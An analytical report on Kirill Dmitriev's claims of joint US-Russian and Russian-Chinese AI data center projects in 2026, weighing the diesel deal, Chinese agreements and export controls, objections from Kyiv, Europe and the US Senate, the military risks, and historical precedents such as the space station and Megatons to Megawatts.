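Dmitriev said in October that the diesel deal had broken the ice and that he hoped joint data centers could get started before the end of what Moscow calls its special military operation, according to Business Today (2026). He seems to reason that a president who can license Russian diesel during a war can license other things too.

That much is true, and the diesel deal wasn't the first example, since the Treasury had been licensing Russian oil cargoes since March. Dmitriev could also point to New York Times reporting, which Dnews summarizes, that the administration has recently left open the possibility of economic deals with Russia before the war ends, as a sign that it wants a genuine reset. The main example is the sale of the foreign assets of Lukoil, a big Russian oil company. Putin raised the sale with Witkoff and Kushner in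 the Kremlin on 5 September, and the Americans reportedly answered that they would work on it. This supports his view better than the diesel deal does, because the envoys were treating business as part of the relationship and not just as a remedy for fuel prices.

But the assets Lukoil is selling, which range from oil fields in Cameroon to filling stations in New Jersey, are all outside Russia. The buyers would not have money tied up in Russia if relations soured again. Aris (2026), in *Russia offers Washington business in exchange for war in the Dmitriev package*, points out that Lukoil is selling because sanctions forced it to.

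The diesel deal also failed at the stage that matters most for a data center, when American companies had Washington's permission but still stayed away from a single shipload of an ordinary product. An importer would have carried the risk for a few weeks, while an investor in a data center would carry it for years and would have to start building under permissions that might last only six months, like the diesel license. Diesel also solved an urgent problem for Trump before an election. A data center in Russia could help an American company that was short of power, but it wouldn't lower anybody's fuel bill. It would also face a less friendly Congress, since the Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January.

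Dmitriev defended the deal until roughly the end of the voyage. On 5 November the Serbian paper Novosti carried his assurance that the tankers were keeping to their route, and he called a Financial Times report that the deal had fallen through "fake", according to the Bulgarian daily Sega. The fuel license and the extra exports are real, but his assurance about the ships proved wrong within days. That is a reason for caution about his accounts of talks, which outsiders can't check the way they can check a ship's route.

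### The October claim about data centers

Dmitriev made his 16 October claim about a list of joint data center projects a week after Trump announced the diesel deal. Kommersant reported that he presented the data centers as an addition to older plans in the Arctic and in liquefied natural gas. Business Today quotes him as saying that the work concerned "Russian and American data centers", which suggests sites in both countries. Some could run on small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts each. Dmitriev admitted that American sanctions were a major obstacle and called the Graham Act, a sanctions law Trump had signed in September, "misguided".

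No one at the White House, the Treasury or the State Department, and no American technology company, seems to have publicly confirmed or denied Russia's claim. Business Today noted in October that neither Washington nor American technology firms had verified the plans, and nothing appears to have changed by early December. Officials may be keeping real talks quiet, or they may see no point in contradicting a Russian envoy they still need. However, the White House did answer the Financial Times about the fate of one tanker of diesel, so it doesn't refuse on principle to comment on business with Russia.

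Some of the apparent American confirmation comes from careless retelling. In February 2026, The Economist's *Will investing in Russia really bring America a $US12 trillion bonanza?* reported that America "has been offered" several deals, among them a nuclear-powered data center and a tunnel under the Bering Strait, which means the offer came from Russia. The Russian site Gazeta.ru reported that the American side was discussing a large nuclear-powered data center with Russia, and Haqqin, a site in Azerbaijan, wrote that the United States had discussed the idea with Russia. The Economist had reported only that America received the proposal.

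Dmitriev said in Shenzhen on 18 November, during the APEC summit, that he had met American businesspeople there and discussed energy and data centers with them. He wouldn't name them, because anyone in American business who works with Russia comes under attack, according to Novosti's *DMITRIJEV RAZGOVARAO SA AMERIKANCIMA*. The only American he named was Jeffrey Sachs, who he conceded is an economist and not a businessman.

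The excuse is believable. Companies refused to deal in Russian diesel even with a license, partly for fear of bad publicity, and an American executive interested in a Russian data center would have good reason to explore it quietly. But the claim is then impossible to check. After the same meetings, he also told Russian television that everybody was preparing for economic development "after the end of the Ukrainian conflict", Kommersant reported. By his own account, then, the Americans he met were thinking about peacetime. That is consistent with what US officials have said all along, but not with his October hope of starting earlier.

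### The Shenzhen declaration

The next day Xi, Putin and Trump held their three-way meeting, the one Dmitriev later connected with a joint data center. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their declaration, which is short. In its four points the leaders:

1. committed to reforming the United Nations;
2. planned to increase the supply of refined petroleum products;
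3. agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction";
4. reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

The text does not mention AI, data centers or investment. Its second point is the closest to business, and it concerns fuel, as did the one US-Russian deal of the autumn. Chinese state media and the Kremlin published the text, but the White House had not released its own document when Daily Sabah reported on it that day.

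Dmitriev had spoken of the meeting, not the declaration, and the leaders may well have discussed AI during their hour or so together. If they did, they published no agreement on it. The Irish Times reported on 25 November that neither Putin nor other Russian officials had mentioned talks on economic cooperation with the United States after the meeting, or after Witkoff and Kushner's visit to Moscow earlier that month.

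Three days before the meeting, the Trump administration had tightened its export controls on AI chips to close loopholes that helped China get them. Trump acknowledged that this might "insult" Xi. Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI center at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times (*'Making history'*) that Washington was looking for limited areas of cooperation with China while trying to restrict China's access to critical parts of the AI supply chain. A data center shared by all three countries would need either chips from that supply chain or Chinese ones.

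In September 2026, after an earlier summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported at the time. Both governments acknowledge the arrangement. The dialogue is about managing risk, and two governments can warn each other about dangerous AI systems without sharing computers, so it is poor evidence that Washington wants joint data centers with China, let alone with Russia. It does show that this administration is willing to announce AI talks with a rival when it has them, and the administration has made no comparable announcement about Moscow.

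### The record since February 2025

Russian officials have added data centers to a long list of projects they have offered the Trump administration. The Kyiv Independent reported that in February 2026 Dmitriev, responding to reports of a $12 trillion offer, valued the whole portfolio at more than $14 trillion. Russia's annual output is a little over $2 trillion. The Economist called the $12 trillion figure hyperbole designed to please Trump. It estimated that even under very favorable assumptions American companies might see $340 billion a year in trade and revenue, and thought it extraordinarily unlikely that this could last for decades.

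Some of the ideas below came from Putin or from the Americans, and Dmitriev promoted them or worked alongside.

| Date | Project | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Putin offers American companies access to rare earths and other minerals, including some in occupied Ukraine | No signed deal in Aris's survey of September 2026 |
| 2025 | Dmitriev promotes joint Arctic energy and mineral projects | Gentry Beach, a Texas investor with ties to the Trump family, signed a gas agreement with Russia's Novatek; Exxon has held talks but publicly denied plans to return |
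| October 2025 | Dmitriev proposes a Bering Strait tunnel for about $8 billion, built in under eight years | Still a proposal; Gazeta.ru gives a cost range of $7 billion to $15 billion |
| February 2026 | Dmitriev claims a project portfolio worth over $14 trillion | No American confirmation |
| September 2026 | Negotiators discuss renewed access for US airlines to Russian airspace | Shelved with the other business incentives, according to The Irish Times; a US official disputes this |
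| 9 October 2026 | Trump announces the diesel deal, and Dmitriev's fund helps with it | US license until April 2027; higher Russian exports, but none unloaded in the United States |
| 16 October 2026 | Dmitriev says a list of joint data center projects exists and promises new initiatives soon | No project named and no American confirmation |
| 27 November 2026 | Dmitriev foresees a data center shared with the US and China in two to three years | No agreement, site or partner announced |

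Over these 21 months, only one idea led to a formal act by the US government, the diesel license, and only one led a private American, Beach, to sign anything. Aris also cites Anton Gerashchenko, a former Ukrainian deputy interior minister, who thinks real normalization would begin only when American companies put new money into projects inside Russia. Gerashchenko is not neutral, but his test is sensible for data centers too, and no project on the list has clearly met it.

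The war explains much of this. Deals prepared for peacetime may produce little until there is peace, and Dmitriev's contacts could prove valuable if the fighting stops. But if the war stalled these projects, the data centers will probably have to wait for peace too, even though he talked in October about starting sooner.

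## What China and other countries have offered and confirmed

China has agreed in writing to far more on AI with Russia than the United States has. In 2026 China and Russia agreed on joint research, common technical standards and a new international AI organization. Dmitriev says Chinese partners are also keen to build data centers in Russia, but Chinese officials do not seem to have said anything about this in public.

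### The claim about China

Dmitriev made the claim around the time of Putin's state visit to Beijing on 19 and 20 May 2026. On 19 May he told reporters that the Russians were talking with Chinese partners about projects in AI, logistics and infrastructure, Vesti reported. His comment to state television that month about "huge" interest is oddly worded in Russian. News.ru quotes him as saying the Chinese are hugely interested in "whether one can build data centers in Russia". Taken literally, this means they asked whether it was possible, as any company considering a site would. The remark may well be accurate, but it is not evidence that they offered to build any.

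Dmitriev's fund signed agreements with Chinese partners during the visit. Gazeta.ru lists one with an architecture group on infrastructure and investment, one on civil space facilities, and one on helping companies enter markets in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional bloc that includes Russia, China, India and Kazakhstan. Dmitriev announced the agreements and described none as an AI project. An infrastructure agreement could later cover a data center, but he was promoting data centers that week and would surely have mentioned one.

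### What Chinese officials have said

Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the clearest Chinese endorsement of AI work with Russia on 17 July, when he met Oreshkin in Shanghai. Wang said China was ready to work with Russia on the healthy, safe and orderly development of AI, and to make AI an important addition to the two countries' strategic coordination, according to the Egyptian site El Balad, which cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Oreshkin was in Shanghai to attend the World AI Conference and to sign, for Russia, the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

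Asked twice about AI cooperation, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said on 19 August that every country has the right to choose its own partners, and on 25 August that China would continue to work on AI with all countries, Sputnik reported. The second question was about humanoid robots, and neither answer mentioned Russia.

Xi and Putin's joint statement of 20 May, published in Chinese by the Hong Kong news site HK01, is slightly more specific. It lists AI among the fields to expand, between the digital economy and cross-border e-commerce, and subjects the whole list to each country's laws and development priorities. The economic part covers topics as specific as pet food and giant pandas but doesn't mention data centers. The closest it comes is a promise to explore a software partnership that would support "digital infrastructure". From Cyberia's *Putin and Xi Plan for Co(de)dependence*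 points out that the two countries are only starting to explore this, and that Russian security officials are well aware of Chinese espionage and unlikely to welcome Chinese software into industry.

The statement also has a sentence on military AI. In *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026), Digital Watch took it to mean that the two countries would collaborate on developing and using military AI. RIA Novosti quotes vaguer wording, in which the countries promise to cooperate "on questions of" military use, bilaterally and in international forums, and cite as an example a group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons. The two governments may mean little more than coordinating their diplomacy. Even so, an American company that shared a data center with both countries would have to explain the sentence to Congress.

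The most detailed document is the communiqué that prime ministers Li Qiang and Mikhail Mishustin signed in St Petersburg on 21 October. According to Xinhua's text, an existing Russian-Chinese working group on AI will set up a committee of experts. The two countries will support joint research, train engineers together, align their AI standards and hold an academic conference in China in 2027. Russian officials will also go to China to learn from its experience with civilian AI.

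The communiqué includes a plan to train models together in a pilot project covering industry, medicine and the environment. The project will use federated learning, in which each institution trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The partners combine these changes, send out an improved copy and repeat the process. This suits two countries that want to cooperate but keep their data to themselves. They also don't need a shared building, because each side can use its own computers.

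The promised improvements to cross-border land cables would help a Siberian data center with Chinese customers, but the communiqué's sections on trade, technology and investment don't mention such a center. The industries it names for investment projects include raw materials, vehicles, shipbuilding, forestry and mining. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) led with AI in its account of the meeting, but the list of key areas it quotes from the Chinese foreign ministry doesn't include AI.

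The communiqué is a signed document, which puts joint research and training at step 3 on the five-step scale. Data centers remain at step 1.

### Deals with Chinese companies and universities

The RDIF's newest Chinese agreement, with Yunze Capital, dates from 18 November, nine days before Dmitriev spoke at AI Journey. It covers advanced materials, industrial automation, and aerospace, maritime and deep-sea technologies, according to TASS's *RDIF, Yunze Capital agree on long-term investment partnership*. AI isn't on the list, though industrial automation could involve some. The partners also want to help companies enter each other's markets, and they are considering a joint fund. Inc. Russia reported that they have not disclosed the possible fund's size, which companies would take part, or any starting dates.

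Yunze would be an unusual partner for a large data center, because an investor in young laser companies doesn't normally fund such projects. Pipeseed's *Yunze Capital*, an entry in an investor database, describes a Shanghai firm that has backed just over eight startups, all in China and mostly at the earliest stage. Its main interests are manufacturing, aerospace and lasers. The count may be low, since such databases miss deals.

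The RDIF has a longer record with other Chinese partners. On 31 August Dmitriev said there had been more than 50 joint investments worth over 800 billion rubles (a little under $10 billion at November's exchange rate), according to Vesti's *Объем инвестиций РФПИ с Китаем превысил 800 млрд рублей*. He had given the same figures in May, and he didn't say how much of the money was Chinese. His examples were St Petersburg's Pulkovo airport, a Moscow toll road and a hydroelectric project in Karelia, in northwestern Russia. They show that the fund can bring Chinese investors into big construction projects, which would be useful experience for building a data center.

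The Russian fund and the China Investment Corporation, a state fund that manages part of China's foreign reserves, also once planned to create a research fund of at least $1 billion, with each side paying half. The joint fund was to invest in AI, new materials and space technology in both countries, according to EWDN's *Russian sovereign fund agrees $3 billion high-tech investment partnerships*. If the joint fund had produced a notable AI project, Dmitriev would probably have mentioned it alongside the airport and the road.

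Sberbank's account of its work with China is more practical. According to AI Alliance's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026), the bank's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, told the Chinese outlet SINA in July that talks had reached the stage of concrete projects in three areas: joint degrees for AI engineers, common approaches to the safety and accountability of AI systems, and technology for cybersecurity and smart cities. Vedyakhin also chairs the alliance's supervisory board. He did not include data centers, which suggests that no Chinese company is close to building one in Russia. Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, is short of computing capacity and would be an obvious customer.

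Skoltech, a technology institute in Moscow, also signed an agreement in May with Qingdao University of Science and Technology to set up a joint laboratory on AI for industry (Skoltech, 2026).

The fullest description of a shared data center network came from a Russian executive. On 21 July Pavel Voronin, head of the cloud company MTS Web Services, suggested an AI partnership with China that would expand data centers in Siberia and the Russian Far East, according to TASS's *MTS Web Services proposes creating Russia-China AI alliance*. He wanted it to be based on more cross-border communication lines and new energy infrastructure. The parent group's press service added that the Russian side could supply Russian-language data, cultural context and material from industry and science, while the Chinese side could supply the model architecture, computing resources, hardware and training technology.

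### What Beijing could gain

Chinese AI companies want customers abroad. Some already sell through American cloud services, and many publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces, so that foreign developers will build on them, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Russia is a natural market, especially where American companies won't sell, and Chinese firms are willing to do business there. China Daily reported that trade between the two countries passed $185 billion in the first eight months of 2026, up 28.4% from a year earlier.

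Cheap electricity may appeal less, because Chinese companies could well be shorter of chips than of power. Washington restricts their access to advanced chips and tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. As long as Chinese companies can power all the chips they get, each chip sent to Siberia leaves one fewer for developers in China.

China also tends to bargain hard over Russian energy. Moscow has long wanted to build Power of Siberia 2, a 2,600-kilometer pipeline that would carry 50 billion cubic meters of gas a year to China through Mongolia. Russia's Gazprom said in September 2025 that both sides had agreed to move forward. At the May 2026 summit the Kremlin claimed a "general understanding on the parameters", but Xi didn't mention the pipeline, and the price was still unsettled, according to AsiaOne's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US*. The talks are real even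 though China says little about them, so its silence about data centers is only weak evidence that Dmitriev invented China's interest. The pipeline also suggests that real interest can last for years without producing a contract.

China wants to present itself as the leader of a broad group of countries, and Russia's support for the Chinese-initiated World AI Cooperation Organization helps it do so without any construction in Russia. From Cyberia notes that Russia formally welcomed the initiative in the May statement and offered no comparable one of its own. Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov discussed the organization with a Chinese colleague in July. The Russian side said the organization would put developing countries first and seek equal access to advanced AI for all, Sputnik reported. More than 25 countries are taking part, according to a headline on Sputnik's Arabic site.

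Beijing also wants stable relations with Washington. In May, a week before he received Putin, Xi received Trump, and the two agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls as US trade truce* (2026) reported that they agreed in September to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. A Chinese company that shipped advanced computers to Russia would put some of this at risk, and Chinese banks already fear US penalties over Russian business.

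A data center shared by all three countries would ease that worry, since the United States could hardly punish China for joining a project that it had joined itself. But the data center would contradict a reported US plan to keep the American and Chinese AI industries apart. According to Sputnik, the Chinese journalist whose question Lin answered on 19 August cited reports that the US government planned to tell partner countries they could not belong to both countries' AI "ecosystems".

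Johnson (2026), in *Geopolitical Socialism*, argues instead that China and Russia are entering a phase of institutionalized interdependence, which Beijing guides in order to change the global order. If he is right, China might build in Siberia for political reasons even at a loss. The October communiqué, with its working groups, committees and exchanges on almost every subject, fits his view quite well. It fits less well with the idea that China is about to send Russia large amounts of computing equipment, because China could have announced that there.

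### Which projects China's draft export controls would catch

On 16 October, the day Dmitriev spoke of a list of data center projects with the Americans, Beijing proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a license for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials took comments until 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the scope was still unsettled.

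The draft rule that matters most for a project in Russia would require companies to get a license to export the core technology of some large models trained on "important data". It would apply to those that have at least two trillion parameters (individual weights) or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. "Important data" is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, The Straits Times reported. The draft also covers chip designs and computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips that train models.

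Installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not, according to Okaz's *الصين تتحرك لتقييد تصدير 23 تقنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a Saudi report. Installing the model abroad sends its weights out of China, while remote use leaves them on the provider's machines.

Applied to the projects that Russians have discussed, the draft would probably work out as follows.

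| Project in Russia | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Russian customers use a Chinese model over the internet | Free, and needs no data center in Russia |
| A Russian data center runs a Chinese model whose weights are already public | Free |
| A Chinese company runs its own covered model on servers it owns in Russia | An export, but could qualify for an automatic license |
| A Chinese company installs a covered model on Russian or jointly owned servers | Needs a license |
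| A Chinese company gives a joint venture its chip designs or advanced cluster technology | Needs a license if the technology exceeds the thresholds |
| A Chinese company sells finished chips | Probably outside the draft, which controls technologies and not ordinary goods |
| Russian and Chinese researchers train a new model together | Easier treatment for joint research, but a license for any covered technology the Chinese side brings |
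| A Chinese company supplies high-performance AI agents for Russian defense or core government systems | Banned |

The draft restricts the rental least and is stricter on joint ownership, which would help Russian developers more. It would also restrict the MTS plan if the architecture and training technology that China was to provide came from China's best models.

Leonhard Xu, a consultant at the Berlin firm Sinolytics, told The National that licenses are not bans, and China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. China calls Russia a priority partner and could approve Russian projects quickly. It could also hold them back while it bargained with Moscow over gas or with Washington over tariffs.

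Under the part of the system already in force, Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since 16 October, including exports already under way, according to ChinaTalk. Registration covers licensing a technology abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. A Chinese company preparing to share a listed technology with a Russian partner would therefore have to tell its government, but not the public.

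In July, before the draft appeared, Vedyakhin discussed restrictions on access to Chinese models and took them as proof that Russian companies were right to build their own, AI Alliance reported. The same week, Alimov condemned "some capitals," evidently Western ones, for denying developing countries the computing power, software and hardware to create AI models, Sputnik reported.

### The "other countries"

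Dmitriev has not said which other countries are interested. Kazakhstan is a reasonable guess, because its president took part in AI Journey the day before Dmitriev spoke there. In the August interview where he gave the total for China, Dmitriev also named Kazakhstan and India as important investment partners, but he was talking about investment in general.

The Gulf is more promising because he has succeeded in raising money there. In June 2025 the RDIF and Skoltech announced a partnership to expand technological cooperation with the United Arab Emirates, according to Skoltech (2025). Both partners are Russian, so the announcement reflects what Moscow wants and doesn't confirm that the Emirates have agreed to anything. The partnership also supports a research center that Skoltech and China's Nanjing University founded in 2024. The RDIF's older $3 billion package of high-tech partnerships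 included Middle Eastern investors as well as the Chinese state fund.

According to a Vesti headline of 1 October, Russia is interested in the AI projects of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, China, India and the Emirates. This is Russian interest in its partners, the reverse of what Dmitriev described.

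## The objections, and the reply that shared projects build trust

No joint data center exists yet. The objections come mostly from the dispute over the diesel deal in October 2026, when Ukraine, European leaders and a group of US senators explained why they think it is wrong to do business with Russia while the war goes on. Much of what they said also applies to a data center, with the added worry that its computers could help the Russian army.

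### Kyiv's objection

Zelensky called the diesel deal "an investment in a war that must be ended", according to Cyprus Mail's *Zelenskiy says letting Russia sell diesel to US is ‘investment in war’* (2026). He objected partly because Russia can spend the money on weapons, and partly because Washington gave Russia something it wanted without Russia giving anything up, whereas he wanted de-escalation "on a reciprocal basis". A Ukrainian delegation was in the United States for peace talks when Trump announced the deal, and Zelensky said his team was "simply being used as a front".

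UNN's *Zelenskyy criticized Trump's deal with Russia on diesel* (2026) reported that he made the case again at an EU summit in Brussels. He said Russian diesel could never make up for the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz but would give Putin more money. He also said that he had learned from the media about an energy truce Trump said he had arranged, and that Russia had kept attacking Ukrainian energy sites.

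The money argument is much weaker for a data center than for the diesel deal. At $100 a barrel, far below the American pump price, the deal's 36 million barrels would bring in $3.6 billion. A 100-megawatt data center running at full capacity all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, which at an assumed 5 cents each would earn Russia about $44 million. A campus ten times that size would earn about an eighth as much in a year as the diesel. Rent, taxes and construction work would add something, but much of the investment would go to imported chips.

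The reward argument applies fully here, because an American company building in Russia during the war would show Putin that he could keep fighting and still get the relationship he wanted. Zadorozhnyy reported in *'Only on Russia's terms'* in March 2026 that officials in Kyiv feared Washington might tie economic incentives to concessions in the negotiations. At worst, Ukraine would give up land as part of a deal that gave Russia the data centers.

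### Objections from Europe and the US Senate

Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was for years one of Trump's ideological allies in Europe, but they had fallen out by the summer. On 14 October she told the Italian Senate that the deal was "very risky". According to The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's diesel deal 'legitimizes Moscow' while it bombs Ukraine, Italy's Meloni says*, she said the benefits were doubtful and there were three clear risks: legitimizing Moscow while it bombs Ukrainian cities, giving it new revenue for the war, and weakening the leverage of sanctions. UNN's *This will weaken sanctions and legitimize Moscow* (2026) reports that she also said this went against everything Western states, including the United States, had done to force Putin to negotiate.

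Sanctions work only if many countries accept the cost of refusing Russian business, and each exemption gives other countries a reason to ask for their own. A German manufacturer that gave up its Russian customers in 2022 would ask why an American cloud company could open in Siberia. A jointly owned building would probably also do more for Moscow's legitimacy than a fuel shipment, because it would carry American and Russian names for decades.

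Four Republican and two Democratic senators said on 11 October that the United States should not give Putin a "financial lifeline", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bipartisan group of senators calls for Trump administration to reverse Russian diesel* (2026). Two days later, six senators from each party, including the Republican Mitch McConnell, wrote to Trump that the diesel deal was "a gift to our adversary". They argued that its revenue would also help Russia's security cooperation with China, Iran and North Korea, and that economic pressure would improve Trump's negotiating position, according to CBS News' *Bipartisan senators urge Trump to rescind Russian diesel deal*.

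The senators wanted Trump to use the Graham Act's sanctions against Russia and "the chief enablers of its war, in particular China", according to The Kyiv Independent's *US senators urge Trump to drop Russian diesel deal*. A data center shared with Russia and China would reward the two governments the senators want to sanction.

Trump answered that the diesel was for the world market, which had "suffered with high prices", according to NPR's *Bipartisan group of senators call on Trump to rescind Russian diesel deal* (2026). He could hardly defend a data center on the same grounds. Senator John Barrasso, a Republican who defended the president's "tough decisions" on energy, still urged him to enforce the sanctions law.

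### What the computers could do for the Russian army

AI chips that train a shopping assistant one day can train a program to recognize tanks in drone video the next. Opponents of a joint data center can point to good recent evidence that Russia would use it for such military work.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia's national AI strategy aims to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030, to support both civilian and defense work. CSIS also found that Russia has had most success with military AI in companies that also sell to civilian customers. RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling* reports that the head of the Russian defense ministry's AI department has said that technology passes between the military and civilian sectors in both directions. To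 keep a promise that a data center will stay civilian, a company would therefore have to separate its civilian work from its military work.

Russia's national goal for 2030 is one exaflop of computing power, which is small enough that a joint project could matter a lot. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can deliver an exaflop at the precision developers commonly use to train AI. In the more exact arithmetic of scientific supercomputers, it takes perhaps 15,000 to 30,000. A 100-megawatt data center with something like 100,000 such chips would exceed the goal by either measure, and a modest share of its capacity would greatly help any Russian developer.

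The Russian army has many uses for AI. Drones now carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions, and in 2025 the army began systematically collecting drone video, flight data and strike results, partly to train models, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Russia has probably also used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that Svod, a new system for commanders, combines satellite images, aerial reconnaissance and intelligence reports into one picture and helps officers decide what to do.

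Spies and propagandists could use the capacity too. Russia.Post reports that the British minister Pat McFadden has said Russia is trying to use AI to enhance cyberattacks on Britain's infrastructure. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian investigation, traces fake text, photos and videos made with AI back to 2022. Producing such material for millions of people, or sifting through stolen files, mostly means running trained models at high volume, which data centers do routinely.

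But Russia has managed all this without a joint data center. Its drones carry small commercial processors, and 57% of those in the wreckage CSIS studied came from American companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a supposedly Russian-made computer, the Delta Sprut XL, that runs on smuggled AI chips. Russian military developers also adapt open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen and run them on their own closed systems.

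The Russian army is weakest at analyzing text, which it rates as early and experimental, and large language models need a lot of computing. CSIS, however, blames immature designs, a shortage of certified software and poor organization. More chips wouldn't fix poor organization. So refusing to build a data center wouldn't stop Russian military AI, but building one could still speed it up.

The risk would depend on the arrangement. Joint ownership looks riskiest, because Russian partners would get a share of the capacity and could run what they liked on it. A rental would be safer if the foreign company controlled the machines and chose the customers, although a Russian front company could still rent computing time through an intermediary. Even civilian use could help the army indirectly. If Sberbank moved its civilian work to foreign machines, it would free its own for the army, and inspectors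 at the joint data center would see nothing wrong.

Researchers can develop a model jointly without sharing a building, and the risk is that they take home files and know-how. A model that reads chest X-rays is less worrying than a general model that writes software. If Russians only invested in a data center in the United States and took profits instead of computing time, the Russian army would gain hardly anything except money. Talks on AI accidents, or a hotline for reporting them, would carry almost no military risk, since nobody would have to hand over a chip or a model.

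### The case for building together

Dmitriev answers that business makes peace more likely. At an investment forum in Riyadh in October 2025, he said that joint investment, science, energy and infrastructure were the path to peace and prosperity, Gazeta.ru reported. He gave the example of Saudi Arabia, with which his fund had carried out 70 projects. He said Russia and Saudi Arabia had turned political disagreement into partnership, and cited their oil agreement, OPEC+, as a source of stability in world energy. Witkoff's hopes for shared prosperity rest on the same idea, as did the joint investments in the 28-point plan.

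The reply that shared projects build trust combines two arguments, and either can fail without the other. The first is that a government with something to lose will be more reluctant to start a conflict. The second is that people who work together get to know each other and keep talking when their governments fall out. The second argument has some appeal for AI. Engineers who ran a data center together would have to agree on who can shut a model down, what counts as an accident and whom to call in an emergency, and governments will need answers to those questions anyway.

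The Belfer Center's *A Flawed Path to Peace* calls the first argument, as it appeared in the 28-point plan, "speculative and unsupported". It also warns against making peace in Ukraine depend on the success of a US-Russian business agreement. If the venture went bankrupt or the partners quarreled over profits, part of the incentive to keep the peace would disappear, and Ukraine could do nothing about it.

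A data center in Russia would also create lopsided stakes. Russia would risk losing a tenant, while the American company would have billions of dollars of chips on Russian soil and a strong interest in good relations with the Kremlin. If Russia then attacked another country, the company might well lobby Washington to go easy, which would restrain the United States rather than Russia.

Washington and Beijing set up a channel for AI incidents without building anything together. After the Shenzhen summit, Wang Yi said that China, Russia and the United States would keep coordinating at working level, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three countries could add AI to those talks immediately. A shared project might make the discussion more practical, but they don't need one to start talking.

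### The space station and the uranium deal

Americans and Russians have built things together before, and two of those projects succeeded on their own terms.

The United States brought Russia into its plans for a space station in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000. The two countries depend on each other to run it, because Russian engines help keep the station in orbit and American solar panels supply power to the Russian section. Under a 1998 agreement, each partner controls its own modules and shares the technical data needed for joint work, subject to export rules.

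The International Space Station partnership did not stop Russia from invading Georgia in 2008, seizing Crimea in 2014 or launching the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though it survived all three. In 2014 NASA suspended most of its contacts with Russia but exempted the station, and astronauts and cosmonauts kept flying together after 2022. Having a stake in the station influenced Washington's behavior at least as clearly as Moscow's. In 2005, with the space shuttle's retirement ahead, Congress relaxed a law that restricted payments to Russia because of weapons transfers to Iran. For nine years after the last shuttle flight in 2011, NASA could get its astronauts to the station only by buying seats on Russian rockets.

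Megatons to Megawatts was a plainer commercial deal. Under an agreement signed in 1993, Russia took 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and diluted it into reactor fuel. It then shipped the fuel to the United States, which paid around $17 billion for it. At its peak the program supplied about a tenth of American electricity. American monitors visited the Russian plants, where instruments measured how much material flowed through and how enriched it was. Russian monitors could visit American plants to check that the fuel stayed in civilian use.

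That program did make the world safer, because the weapons material is gone whatever the two governments now think of each other. But it did no more than the station to restrain Russian policy. Russia fought Georgia while the shipments were under way and sent troops into Crimea less than three months after the last one arrived in December 2013.

Neither project was big enough to fairly test whether business prevents war. Russia's gas trade with Europe was big enough, and Putin still invaded Ukraine. The precedents better support the claim that shared projects keep channels open, since the space station kept two hostile governments working together through a war.

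The two precedents are a poor guide to the military risk of a data center. The uranium program took dangerous material out of Russia, while a data center would bring useful chips in. Monitors could measure the uranium passing through a pipe. They could count the chips in a data center just as easily, but they would need access to software and records that companies and armies keep secret to find out what the chips were calculating. A joint data center would need stricter controls than either precedent had, and nobody has proposed any.

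### Which should come first, peace or business

The disagreement is narrower than the language suggests. The critics mostly disagree with Dmitriev about when Americans should do business with Russia again, and few of them say it should never happen.

Washington began by putting peace before business. In February 2025 Witkoff said he expected American companies to return to Russia if there was a peace deal, according to Reuters' *Trump envoy says US firms may do business in Russia*. The Kremlin has come to resent that order. In March 2026 Peskov called the link to a Ukrainian settlement "wrong" and said it hurt American companies too. He complained again on 1 October, saying the two countries could already be working on joint projects, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Regrets U.S. Still Links Economic Ties to Peace in Ukraine* (2026). The diesel deal eight days later was one exception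 to that link.

Promising business after the war is also different from doing business during it, and the past two years offer some evidence on both.

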